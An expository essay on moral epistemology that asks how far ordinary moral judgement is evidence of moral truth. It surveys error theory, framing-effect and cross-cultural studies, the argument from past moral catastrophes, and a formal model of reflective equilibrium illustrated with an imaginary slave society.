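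Ideology critique gives little reason to doubt that it is wrong to break a promise for convenience, since that judgement protects weak people as well as strong ones. It applies more to what people are expected to promise. In a society where every bride vows to obey her husband, people may condemn a wife who disobeys him for breaking her word. They are right that she broke it, but nobody asked her husband to make the same vow, and she may have had no way to support herself except by marrying.

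These critics all call something unjust, but if ideology has shaped everyone's moral judgement, it has shaped theirs too, and if they can still rely on their own judgement, others may want to do the same. The critics claim only that some ordinary judgements deserve more trust than others. Haslanger begins with complaints from people whom a practice harms, and treats each complaint as a hypothesis that still needs testing. In the women's groups of the 1960s and 1970s, for example, members compared experiences that each had thought of as her own private problem, and began to see a pattern. Mills insisted that ignorance implies a truth that people are missing, including moral truth, and he thought that people harmed by a practice were often better placed to see it. Elizabeth Anderson's work on power and the abolition of slavery gives this view some historical support.

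Critics can also begin with facts. *Dangerous Knowledge?* (Farmer 2014) observes that racist, sexist and other inegalitarian views regularly depend on falsehoods, and defends more inclusive ideals by connecting them with more widely held values. For example, slaveholders said that the people they enslaved were incapable of education, while several American states made it a crime to teach them to read. A critic can expose that contradiction without special moral insight. She still needs a moral judgement to conclude that the law was unjust, but it can be one that slaveholders readily made about their own children.

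A complaint isn't proof of injustice, since slaveholders complained about abolition. To decide whose complaints to credit, a critic has to consider who benefits, who has seen the practice from both sides and whose factual claims are accurate, and she will probably need some moral judgement as well. Ideology critique therefore still allows moral practice to count as some evidence, but it gives less weight to the people who benefit from a practice and more to those who object despite having learned to accept it.

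### Mackie's error theory

J. L. Mackie rejected the idea that some people see moral truth better than others. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he agreed with realists that people who call an act wrong mean to ascribe to it a property that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or wants, but he denied that any act has such a property.

One of Mackie's arguments is based on moral disagreement. People disagree about science too, but usually because they have too little evidence or have drawn the wrong conclusions from it. Mackie thought that moral disagreements mostly reflect different ways of life. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously more than the other way round. His other argument is that objective values would be very strange. They would have to bind everyone, whatever each person wanted, and we would need a special faculty to detect them.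 He thought it more likely that people project their attitudes onto the world, partly because a society runs more smoothly when its rules seem to have an authority beyond it.

Terence Cuneo replied in *The Normative Web* (2007) that reasons for belief are just as strange as moral reasons. If the evidence shows that the earth is round, you ought to believe it even if you would rather not. If demands like that don't exist, nobody has a reason to believe error theory. Some error theorists accept this but say their theory is still true. Others think we can understand reasons for belief in a less demanding way, but then a realist may ask why moral reasons can't be understood that way too. Timothy Williamson rejects Mackie's conclusion more directly. As Clarke-Doane reports in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), he holds that talk about what we ought to do often expresses truths independent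 of our minds, and that we know many of them.

If error theory is true, nothing is wrong, so moral practice can't be evidence that anything is. If someone thinks the theory might be true, like the undecided person described earlier, that possibility limits how confident general condemnation can make her that breaking promises is wrong. But the condemnation still supports the view that breaking promises is wrong over the view that it is acceptable.

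### Whether moral experience supports objectivity

Many realists think Mackie took on a heavy burden of proof. We argue about moral questions as if they had answers, worry that we might be mistaken, and seem to find cruelty wrong without deciding that it is. Jonathan Dancy wrote in 1986 that appealing to this experience was the main argument for moral realism, and perhaps the only one. Mackie accepted that a theory so contrary to common sense needs solid support.

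Don Loeb argued in 2007 that he had accepted this too quickly. Much of the evidence is ambiguous. We say that chocolate is better than vanilla in the same grammatical form as a statement of fact, though hardly anyone thinks there is a fact about that. People also say that morality is "all relative". But Loeb's main point is that the argument would fail even if everyone experienced morality as objective. Directing moral inquiries at objective truths doesn't show that there are any, just as praying to God doesn't show that God exists.

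Loeb considers several ways to fill the gap. One is to say that moral facts best explain why morality seems objective. But whether moral facts explain anything is one of the main disputes between realists and their opponents, so realists can't assume they do in order to settle who has the burden of proof. Another is to say that we may keep our beliefs, or trust how things seem, until we have a reason not to. In reply, Loeb imagines finding himself believing, without evidence, that the next lottery number will be even. Holding the belief doesn't make it at all reasonable, even if many other people hold it too.

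Defenders of reflective equilibrium might answer that if the beliefs a person ends up with are justified, those she started with must have had some credibility to pass on. Loeb replies that this would give some credibility to the lottery belief as well. Suppose he believes that each passenger on his bus is a non-human from a nearby planet. The theory that Martians have taken over the bus would tie these beliefs together neatly, but that would not support the theory. He suggests that only beliefs that can survive a good deal of reflection might gain some credibility, perhaps because we can explain them in a way that makes them likely to be true.

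Loeb's standard closely resembles Kelly's rule that agreement supports a claim only if the claim's truth helps to explain the agreement. Loeb's standard may be too strict, since it seems to count against arithmetic as well. However, disputed moral questions lack the record of independent agreement that arithmetic has.

Loeb thinks that neither defenders nor critics of moral objectivity start with a presumption in their favour. He doesn't claim to have shown that morality isn't objective. If he is right, morality's seeming objective is by itself no evidence about whether there are objective moral truths. This leaves open how well people's judgements would indicate which acts are wrong if there were such truths.

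### What ordinary people think about moral objectivity

Psychologists have tested whether people experience morality as objective. In a 2008 study, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave American students statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and tastes. The students said whether each statement was true, false or an opinion. They then learned that someone else disagreed, and said whether that person was mistaken or it was possible that neither of them was.

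On average, the students rated ethical statements almost as objective as factual ones and much more objective than conventions or tastes. But their answers varied widely across moral issues. They tended to think there was a fact about whether it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday, but to treat abortion and assisted dying as matters of opinion. In later work, Goodwin and Darley found that people regard a moral claim as more objective when they think others agree with it. If so, the impression that a claim is objective may partly reflect its perceived popularity, and we shouldn't count it as evidence in addition to the agreement.

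The questions are also ambiguous. A student might call a view on abortion an opinion because she thinks the issue is hard to settle, even though she believes it has a right answer. Another might be so sure of her own view that she says someone who disagrees is mistaken, even though she has no opinion about what makes her view correct.

Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright tried to avoid these problems in two surveys published in 2020. They asked about moral objectivity in several ways and gave people a wider choice of positions, including that moral truth depends on a person's own beliefs or on those of her culture. In their main study, most participants denied that there were objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that moral truth depended on both their own beliefs and the dominant beliefs in their culture. The wider choice of answers probably explains part of the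 difference from the earlier results. People may also have no settled view until a researcher asks for one.

Pölzler and Wright suggest that there may now be a presumption against realism. By Loeb's standard this inference is no better than the realist's, since people could be as wrong in thinking that morality depends on them as in thinking that it doesn't. But the surveys also count against Mackie's view, which requires that ordinary speakers claim objectivity. Someone who says that breaking a promise is wrong, and means only that it is wrong by her own standards and her society's, hasn't made the mistake he attributed to ordinary speakers.

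## How reliable ordinary moral judgement is

Psychologists have recorded how people judge thousands of moral cases, but nobody can check whether those judgements are correct without relying on moral judgement. Psychologists can still check whether a person gives the same answer when only something irrelevant changes, such as the wording (stability), whether all her answers could be true together (consistency), and whether other people answer as she does (agreement).

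Unstable or conflicting moral judgements limit how accurate people can be, but stable and unanimous ones are compatible with any level of accuracy. Similarly, bathroom scales that show 70 kilograms and then 74 a minute later must have been wrong at least once, but scales that show 70 every time may still be four kilograms out. If the neighbours have the same faulty model, their scales will be wrong by the same amount.

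### Changing the order and the wording

Ethicists have had more practice at moral judgement than almost anyone, so they are a good test of whether training makes it more consistent. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of scenarios in different orders to more than 300 professional philosophers, as well as to other academics and members of the public. One pair, from the trolley problem, contrasted pulling the switch with pushing a man into the trolley's path. People usually condemned the push in either order. They usually accepted pulling the switch when they read about it first, but were more likely to condemn it after reading about the push. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups.

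The experimenters also asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a side effect of achieving it. Many philosophers use it to explain why the push is worse than the switch. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the push case first. Schwitzgebel concluded that some philosophers were choosing a principle to fit verdicts that the order had influenced. This would be a serious problem for reflective equilibrium. The woman who revised her principle about lying might have ended up with a different one if she had thought of her friend's play before the murderer.

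Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effects. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

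Of the participants who read the switch case first, 24% rated it and the push case as equally good or bad, compared with 45% of those who read it second. Philosophers shifted about as much as other academics, and instructions to reflect made no detectable difference. Philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or said they had held a stable opinion about it beforehand shifted no less. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the switch case and its partner (either the push case or a version in which a lever drops someone into the trolley's path) alike when they read the switch case first, and 56% did when they read it second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists therefore shifted about three times as much, but there were only about a hundred of them, and the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical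 significance.

The wording test used a story about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other would have a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read about how many people would be saved and others about how many would die, though the outcomes were the same. The researchers combined the results with those from a similar story about a nuclear accident.

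| Participants | Chose the gamble when the wording was "saved" | Chose the gamble when the wording was "die" |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

These very large shifts may not all be mistakes. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone could think either is permissible and choose between them based on the wording without believing anything false. In the trolley studies, Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood pointed out, people who answer after each case may learn something from the first that reasonably affects their answer to the second. To rule this out, researchers need to ask a question after everyone has seen every case. The question about double effect did come at the end, but the 2015 study did not replicate the 2012 result. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading the switch case first and 62% after reading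 it second.

Regina Rini argued that philosophers with settled views should remember them, so those whose answers shifted may never have had settled views. The 2015 study counts against this, although professionals may not like to admit that their opinions are unstable. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen argues that philosophers show their skill with thought experiments by comparing related cases and criticising one another's verdicts, not by rating isolated cases in a questionnaire. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases, an experiment they describe in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. The ethicists showed some of the biases too, but had a slight advantage in some cases. So expertise probably helps a little with quick verdicts, but these experiments don't show how much it helps with slow ones.

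### Why the same numbers reassure some people and alarm others

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that results like these make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that he hadn't worked out how often people's answers change with the framing of a case, which for her includes both wording and order.

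Demaree-Cotton cites an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. Of the people who first read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88% judged the lie worse when he told it to a friend. Of those who read the friend version first, 66% did. The difference is 22 percentage points, so she infers that about 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. Across the significant effects she collected, this share averaged 80% and ranged from 60% to 96%. The average would have been higher if she had included experiments that found no significant effect.

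Sinnott-Armstrong suggested that a belief isn't justified if it has a 45% chance of being false. Demaree-Cotton thinks a 20% chance that the framing determined the answer is low enough for a moral intuition to have some initial credibility. A critic might ask whether she would trust a doctor whose diagnosis depended, one time in five, on which symptom the patient mentioned first. Both can accept the figure and still disagree, because they want to use intuitions for different things. A judgement with an 80% chance of being unaffected by framing may be good enough for deciding whether to tell a friend about a car's faults. It is a much weaker reason to reject a moral theory, especially if the argument depends on several such judgements all being right.

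The 80% also measures how stable people's answers are, not how accurate. With a reversal rate of 20%, accuracy can be at most 90%, because half of the conflicting answers must be wrong. It could be lower, since the people who would never change their answer might all be wrong.

Disagreement among people who read the cases in the same order can lower the limit much further. In the 2015 experiment, 24% of participants in one order and 45% in the other rated the push and the switch alike. Averaged across the two orders, 34.5% were right if the two acts are morally equivalent, and 65.5% if they aren't. So at most about two thirds of the participants can have been right, assuming that their ratings reflected their beliefs and that the question has one correct answer. The effect of order alone would have allowed almost 90% to be right.

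Demaree-Cotton's method can also miss some of the people whom framing affects. Suppose a new wording moves 30 people in 100 from approval to disapproval and 10 the other way. The number who approve falls by only 20, although 40 people changed their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore argue that researchers have to show both versions to the same people. They did this for four types of framing and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of moral judgement.

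Outside the laboratory, several irrelevant influences may act on a judgement at once. If three influences each had an independent 20% chance of reversing a judgement, only about half of judgements (0.8³, or 51%) would remain unchanged. Demaree-Cotton considers this possibility and replies that nobody had yet studied how such influences combine.

Other evidence suggests that the published effects are too large. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants, that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same moral choice. The average difference was half a standard deviation, but it fell to 0.22 once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Roughly, if 50% of people judged an act wrong under one description, a shift of 0.22 would mean that about 59% did so under the other.

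Nearly all these experiments also use dilemmas, which researchers choose because people find them hard. Demaree-Cotton notes that in research outside morality, framing has little or no effect on strongly held attitudes, and she expects everyday moral judgements to be steadier than judgements about trolley cases. That seems likely, since it is hard to imagine a neutral rewording that would persuade most people they may break a promise because it has started to rain. But a steady judgement can still be wrong. A committed slaveholder's approval of slavery would probably have been just as hard to change by rewording the question.

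### What people in different societies agree on

The most useful agreement is between societies that have had little contact. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse published a survey of 60 societies from six regions, using a sample that other researchers had designed to limit the effects of common ancestry and borrowing. They think morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they searched anthropologists' accounts for moral attitudes towards seven kinds of cooperative behaviour.

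They found 962 instances in which people treated one of these behaviours as good or bad, and in 961 they treated it as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of anyone. Other passages showed that the Chuuk generally valued respect for property.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence that people thought it good (out of 60) |
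|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 |

Most of the gaps are there because the anthropologists hadn't written about the subject, and Curry and his colleagues found no society that generally thought any of the seven bad. The figure for fairness is low partly because they didn't count ordinary sharing. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used a computer to search for moral vocabulary in accounts of another 196 societies, and again found most of the seven values in most of them.

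The fact that societies share values such as cooperation is strong evidence against the idea that a society's morality could take any form, but weaker evidence that the shared values are correct. Every society needs people to cooperate, so we would expect every society to praise cooperation whether or not there were moral truths independent of human needs. The shared values are much stronger evidence of their own correctness on Copp's theory, in which moral truth depends on which rules would let a society meet its needs.

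The agreement is also very general. Curry and his colleagues note that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that some allowed people to own other people, so a slave society can count as one that respects property. The psychologist Paul Bloom added, in a published comment on the survey, that people everywhere moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, which have less to do with cooperation. People agree very little on some of these subjects. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 40 countries about homosexuality in 2013, 98% in Ghana and 6% in Spain said it was morally unacceptable. Unless the answer depends on the country, a large share of people in one of the two were mistaken, and we can know this without knowing which country it was.

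### Priorities, intentions and outsiders

People who value the same things may still rank them differently. Curry and his colleagues couldn't measure these rankings, but they had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others put the group first. Two societies could both praise keeping promises and helping relatives but disagree about a man who breaks a contract to feed his brother.

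The largest studies of priorities use the trolley problem. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported how 70,000 people in 42 countries judged three versions of sacrificing one person to save five. Averaged over countries, 81% accepted diverting the trolley onto one person, 72% accepted diverting it onto a loop where it would come back and kill the five if the one person's body didn't stop it, and 51% accepted pushing a man off a footbridge. The three versions ranked in this order in every country, but the proportion who accepted each sacrifice varied a good deal between countries. The participants had volunteered on a website, so they were not a cross-section of their countries.

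Bence Bago and colleagues tested which features of the cases produce this pattern, with more than 27,000 participants in 45 countries. They reported in 2022 that people in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries all objected more to a killing if the killer used his own physical force. In Western countries, force increased objections more when the killer also used the victim's death as a means, but the evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive elsewhere.

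These results fit opposite conclusions about reliability, and a larger sample can't show which is right. Someone who thinks it is worse to kill with one's own hands can say that people all over the world have noticed this, while Singer, who thinks the method of killing makes no moral difference, can say that they have all inherited the same bias.

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, found that societies differ greatly in how much a person's intentions and excuses affect moral judgement. Researchers had once expected to find that people everywhere excuse accidents. The study included just over 300 people in Los Angeles, a Ukrainian village and eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers. Participants heard stories about offences such as theft, violence and poisoning a water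 supply, which varied in whether the person had acted deliberately and whether he had an excuse. People in every society took such things into account to some degree, but for some offences intention made no difference at all. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village, and least on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on intention in large industrial societies may be a fairly recent cultural development.

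Dan Sperber objected in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* that the study had serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. A general difficulty with short stories is that listeners fill in details. Someone who condemns an accidental poisoning as harshly as a deliberate one may believe that anyone who handles poison near a well is unforgivably careless. If so, she disagrees with people in Los Angeles about that case but agrees with them that a person's state of mind matters.

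People on Yasawa generally avoid speculating about what others are thinking. In a 2019 follow-up study, Rita McNamara and colleagues found that Yasawans judged harmful accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, but that this reversed after the researchers prompted them to think about people's thoughts. So the Yasawans could treat intention as important, though they didn't normally do so. This makes the disagreement look less fundamental, but it also means that a brief prompt could change a judgement about blame.

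Agreement among people is least useful as evidence about who is owed moral concern. Curry and his colleagues defined helping one's group to include taking its side in disputes and favouring its members. Their definition of respecting property covered not stealing "from your group at least". Two societies could both fit these definitions while raiding each other. In a 2015 study of seven societies, Daniel Fessler and colleagues found a general tendency to condemn a harmful act less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved of it. Few people would defend the view that an assault is less wrong because it happens in another country. If that view is false, the tendency is a widely shared error, and finding it in more societies wouldn't make it correct.

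### The argument from past mistakes

Most people now think that earlier societies did terrible things with a clear conscience. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams argues that because most societies have unknowingly taken part in serious wrongdoing on a large scale, ours probably does too. He means wrongs closer to slavery or unjust killing than to insults and inconveniences.

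Williams also argues that a society could be badly wrong in many different ways, so it may well be wrong in at least one even if each is unlikely. Suppose there are 20 practices, such as how we treat farm animals, prisoners and foreigners, and each has a 5% chance of being a grave wrong. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one is a grave wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The probability would be lower if the possible mistakes tended to occur together. For example, several practices might all be wrong only if animals matter much more than most people think.

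The argument from history assumes that past societies acted wrongly, which we can know only if our own moral judgement is good enough to recognise wrongdoing. If ordinary judgement were worthless, we would have no grounds for calling slavery a catastrophe. Someone might hope that if our judgement is good enough to condemn the past, it is also good enough to keep us from doing anything comparable.

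Judging past societies accurately is not good evidence that we judge our own accurately, because other people's mistakes are easier to see than one's own. We lose nothing by condemning slavery in ancient Athens, whereas Athenians who condemned it would have had to give up their slaves or admit to living off an injustice. So we could be right about them and still misjudge the practices we profit from. The argument therefore requires present judgement to be reliable about some subjects, but not all.

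We can show that whole societies make moral errors without relying on our own moral judgement. Unless moral truth varies between societies, a society that approved of slavery and one that condemns it can't both be right, so at least one has been wrong about something very important. This doesn't show that societies do terrible things, because if slavery had been permissible, those who condemned it would have been mistaken without necessarily harming anyone.

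Another reply to Williams is that societies learn. Many have stopped persecuting heretics and keeping slaves, so a record that includes those practices may make our own prospects look worse than they are, just as the crash rate of the 1930s would overstate the risk of flying today. This should lower Williams's estimate somewhat, but people who had ended one abuse could often have made the same argument while continuing another. The United States, for example, abolished slavery in 1865 but didn't guarantee women the vote until 1920.

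In many known moral mistakes, the people who approved of a practice benefited from it and gave little weight to those it harmed, who had little say. This pattern would be a useful guide to where present mistakes are likely to be, but the sample is biased because it includes only errors that people have since recognized. It leaves out any mistake we share with nearly every earlier society.

### Where ordinary judgement deserves most and least trust

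The case for trusting ordinary judgement is strongest for familiar wrongs between people who have to live together, such as cheating a partner, neglecting a child, hurting someone for fun or breaking a promise for convenience. Most people have been on both sides of a broken promise, and the person let down can usually complain. Curry and his colleagues counted fulfilling a contract and paying a debt as returning favours, and people in at least 43 of their 60 societies thought returning favours was good. Someone who isn't persuaded by the debunking arguments could reasonably suppose that people get about 90% of such questions right, which gives their verdict a Bayes factor of 9.

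The case for trusting ordinary moral judgement is much weaker when familiar values conflict, as when someone could save a stranger's life by breaking a promise, or has caused serious harm by accident. People rank the values differently, and on the hardest cases many change their answer when the cases are reordered or reworded. If a typical person is right about such a question 60% of the time, her verdict has a Bayes factor of only 1.5. Adding more people's verdicts helps only to the extent that their errors are independent.

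Ordinary judgement deserves least trust on how to treat people or animals whom the judges see as outsiders, especially if the judges benefit. If our present view of history is even roughly correct, most societies have been wrong on such questions. Stable and widespread approval is very little evidence that the treatment is right, because slavery often had such approval in the societies that practised it. Someone who finds that her neighbours are comfortable with how their country treats foreigners has learned hardly anything about whether that treatment is right.

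## Whether reflection corrects inherited norms or preserves them

Someone who distrusts what her neighbours think about foreigners or slaves may decide to work the question out for herself, but she will reason with beliefs and habits of judgement that she mostly got from the same neighbours.

Peter Singer objected to reflective equilibrium in a 1974 essay on Sidgwick. He suggested that many of our particular moral judgements may come from religions we have given up, from warped views about sex, or from customs that once helped groups survive in conditions that no longer exist. A moral theory that fits such judgements closely will repeat their mistakes. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, summarises the worry as "garbage in – garbage out". People can make their beliefs consistent with small adjustments, so the demand for coherence gives them little reason to change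 much. Mistaken norms would then become entrenched, because the method that is supposed to test them takes them as input.

### A slave society puts its beliefs in order

In an imaginary society, citizens own captives taken in war and the captives' descendants. The citizens believe that nobody may own a person, that captives are property and not persons, and that a captive who kills his owner is guilty of murder. A philosopher among them notices that these beliefs conflict. A cart that rolls over its owner isn't guilty of anything, so if captives can be guilty, they must be more than property.

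She resolves the contradiction by distinguishing full persons from "wards", rather than by concluding that captives are persons and that nobody may own them. Full persons can run their own lives, while wards know right from wrong but need someone to direct them, as ten-year-olds do. Wards can therefore commit murder, but the rule against owning people protects only full persons. She can even criticise owners who let elderly captives starve, since a guardian shouldn't neglect his wards. Some captives may eat better as a result, but none of them is free, and the next critic can no longer point to a contradiction.

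Slaveholding Americans faced the same tension. In a 1788 essay, James Madison had an imaginary Southerner explain that the law treated a slave as property when his master sold him, and as a moral person when it punished him for violence.

The philosopher has reached only a narrow reflective equilibrium, and seeking a wide one might upset her conclusion. The table gives some considerations that could upset it, and beliefs the citizens could use to resist them.

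| Resource | How it could disturb the citizens' view | A belief that would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about people | Captives who escape abroad run farms and govern towns | They are exceptions, or they learned it from their owners |
| A rival principle | Nobody may own anyone who can deserve blame | Children can deserve blame too, and adults rightly govern them |
| An argument from consistency | If clever people may own less clever ones, cleverer foreigners may own the citizens | What matters is which people someone belongs to, not how clever he is |
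| Imagining a change of places | A citizen asks what rules he would accept if he might turn out to be a captive | His rank is part of who he is, so he couldn't have been a captive |

Abraham Lincoln used the argument from consistency in a note from around 1854, writing that if a white man may enslave someone for having darker skin or a weaker mind, then the first paler or cleverer man he meets may enslave him. Defenders of slavery also had to deal with the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated. The Baptist minister Richard Furman argued in 1822 that the rule covers only desires that respect justice and the established order. His example was a father, who wants his son to obey him but isn't thereby obliged to obey his son. In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright classed running away as a disease of slaves, and so treated escapes as a sign that slaves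 needed closer supervision rather than that they wanted freedom.

People can reply in these ways without making a logical mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium points out that a principle or theory affects someone's equilibrium only if she finds it convincing. This also applies to Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they will have. A citizen who finds the exercise absurd can ignore it. Rawls also excludes hesitant judgements, so a citizen who feels uneasy when an owner sells a captive's child, but isn't sure that her unease means anything, would have to disregard it.

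Still, the citizens have to add another belief with each reply, and some of these beliefs are factual claims that could turn out to be false. As the exceptions multiply, a critic can offer them a much simpler theory on which nobody may own anyone. Whether they accept it depends partly on how much they value simplicity compared with keeping their original beliefs.

### A formal model of the trade-off

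Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this trade-off into a formula. They represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences and the logical connections between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of principles from the list, and its content is everything that follows from them. They score each combination of commitments and theory for three qualities:

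- Account ($A$) measures how well the theory matches the commitments.
- Systematicity ($S$) is high when a few principles imply a great deal.
- Faithfulness ($F$) measures how far the person has kept the commitments she started with. She can add new ones at no cost.

Faithfulness counts partly because the starting commitments may have some credibility, and partly because someone who abandons too many of them may have changed the subject. The overall score is

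$$Z = \alpha_A A + \alpha_S S + \alpha_F F$$

The weights $\alpha_A$, $\alpha_S$ and $\alpha_F$ add up to 1, and a higher weight makes a quality matter more. For a list of $n$ sentences, not counting their negations,

$$A = 1 - \left(\frac{a}{n}\right)^2, \qquad S = 1 - \left(\frac{p-1}{c}\right)^2, \qquad F = 1 - \left(\frac{f}{n}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the number of principles, $c$ is the number of sentences in the theory's content, and $f$ is the number of starting commitments the person has dropped or reversed. The penalty $a$ rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence she has no view on but the theory implies.

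To use the model, a person first finds the theory that scores best with her present commitments. She then finds the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always ends and never lowers the score.

Suppose the citizens' list has five sentences:

1. Nobody may own another human being.
2. Nobody may own a citizen.
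3. Nobody may own a foreign guest.
4. Nobody may own an orphan.
5. Citizens may own captives.

Sentence 1 implies sentences 2, 3 and 4 and contradicts sentence 5. The citizens start out accepting every sentence except the first. They could keep slavery by treating each of their four beliefs as a separate principle and rejecting sentence 1. Their theory would then match their commitments perfectly, but it would use four principles to imply five things, so its systematicity would be $1 - (3/5)^2$, or 0.64. Or they could adopt sentence 1 as their only principle and give up slavery. Systematicity would then be 1, and faithfulness would be $1 - (1/5)^2$, or 0.96, because they would have reversed one starting commitment.

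| Outcome | $A$ | $S$ | $F$ | $Z$ with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | $Z$ with weights 0.35, 0.05, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep slavery | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.802 | 0.982 |
| Give up slavery | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.976 |

The table lists the weights in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues use the first set in their own examples, and with it freeing the captives scores much higher than keeping slavery. The second set moves half of the total weight from systematicity to faithfulness, and keeping slavery then scores slightly higher. In this example, keeping slavery scores higher only if faithfulness has more than nine times the weight of systematicity, because giving up one belief in five reduces faithfulness so little. The loss grows steeply if other beliefs depend on slavery. If the citizens had to give up three of the five, faithfulness would fall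 to 0.64.

With the second set of weights, another option scores higher than either of these, at 0.986. The citizens can adopt the principle that nobody may own another human being and accept everything else it implies, but still believe that they may own captives. Beisbart and colleagues wouldn't call this a reflective equilibrium, because they require a person's theory and commitments to be consistent with each other. But it fairly describes many societies that praised human equality and kept slaves.

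### What the simulations can and can't show

Beisbart and colleagues conclude that we can't say whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative until we know the weights. Freivogel tested the charge of conservatism by comparing their model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One, which he calls streamlining, looks for the smallest set of principles that yields the starting commitments and then adjusts the commitments to fit those principles. The other keeps the starting commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. He ran 11,250 setups, combining 225 sets of logical connections, 25 sets of starting commitments and 2 sets of weights, and compared how far the commitments moved, how often inconsistencies survived, and how simple the resulting principles were.

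He reports two sets of results. In one, the model did worse than streamlining at moving away from the starting point, and worse than the other procedure at removing inconsistencies. In the other, it did better than the conservative procedures on all three measures. He concludes that reflective equilibrium isn't too conservative, provided that account and systematicity are weighted heavily. The results cover only two sets of weights, so they are evidence that the method can avoid conservatism, but they don't show how often people who use it do.

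In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) later tried four versions of the model over a much wider range of settings. They declined to draw any general conclusion about how well the versions perform, because the results depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a separate model of a whole community and found that although each member reached an equilibrium, the community rarely settled on a small number of them.

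None of these simulations can show whether reflection improves people's moral beliefs, because the sentences in them have no moral content. A different society might believe that citizens may own captives, debtors and foreigners, but that nobody may own an orphan. The principle that citizens may own anyone too weak to resist would explain the first three beliefs and contradict the last. These beliefs are logically connected in the same way as those in the earlier example, so they get the same scores. The weights that led the earlier society to free its captives would lead this one to enslave its orphans. Freivogel's measures would count that as a success, because the citizens would have moved away from their starting point and ended up with a simpler theory. Whatever the principle, someone who starts out accepting only that principle and everything on the list that follows from it can get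 a perfect score of 1 without changing any commitments.

The model also leaves out some ways people learn. The list of sentences is fixed, so nobody can add a new one after listening to a captive. Every commitment counts equally, however sure of it the person is. Beisbart and colleagues explain how to include background theories, but note that people usually hold these fixed while they reflect. If people held a theory of natural inferiority fixed in this way, it would protect slavery better than any choice of weights.

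### Whether ideal conditions would help

Idealised reflection seems more likely to correct the citizens, since it gives them information they lack. Someone who supports slavery because he thinks captives couldn't manage a farm has a reason to change his mind when he learns that they can. Ideal conditions would also free people from pressure. Several Southern states made it a crime to circulate antislavery writing, and someone who kept quiet about his doubts may have thought he was the only one who had any. If he had felt safe and had known how many others shared his doubts, he might have turned against slavery. People could make these corrections without knowing the right answer in advance.

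Other beliefs would survive because they affect which conditions the citizens regard as ideal. Suppose they agree that a good judge must know what it is like to be a captive. The captives know, but they are angry, and the citizens think that angry people judge badly. So they rely on an owner who has watched captives calmly for years. If a critic suggests that the judge should live as a captive for a while, they can reply that captivity damages the mind, so she shouldn't trust what she thinks during it. People do sometimes discount thoughts for that reason, such as those of someone who hasn't slept for a week. But the citizens misapply the rule because they already look down on captives.

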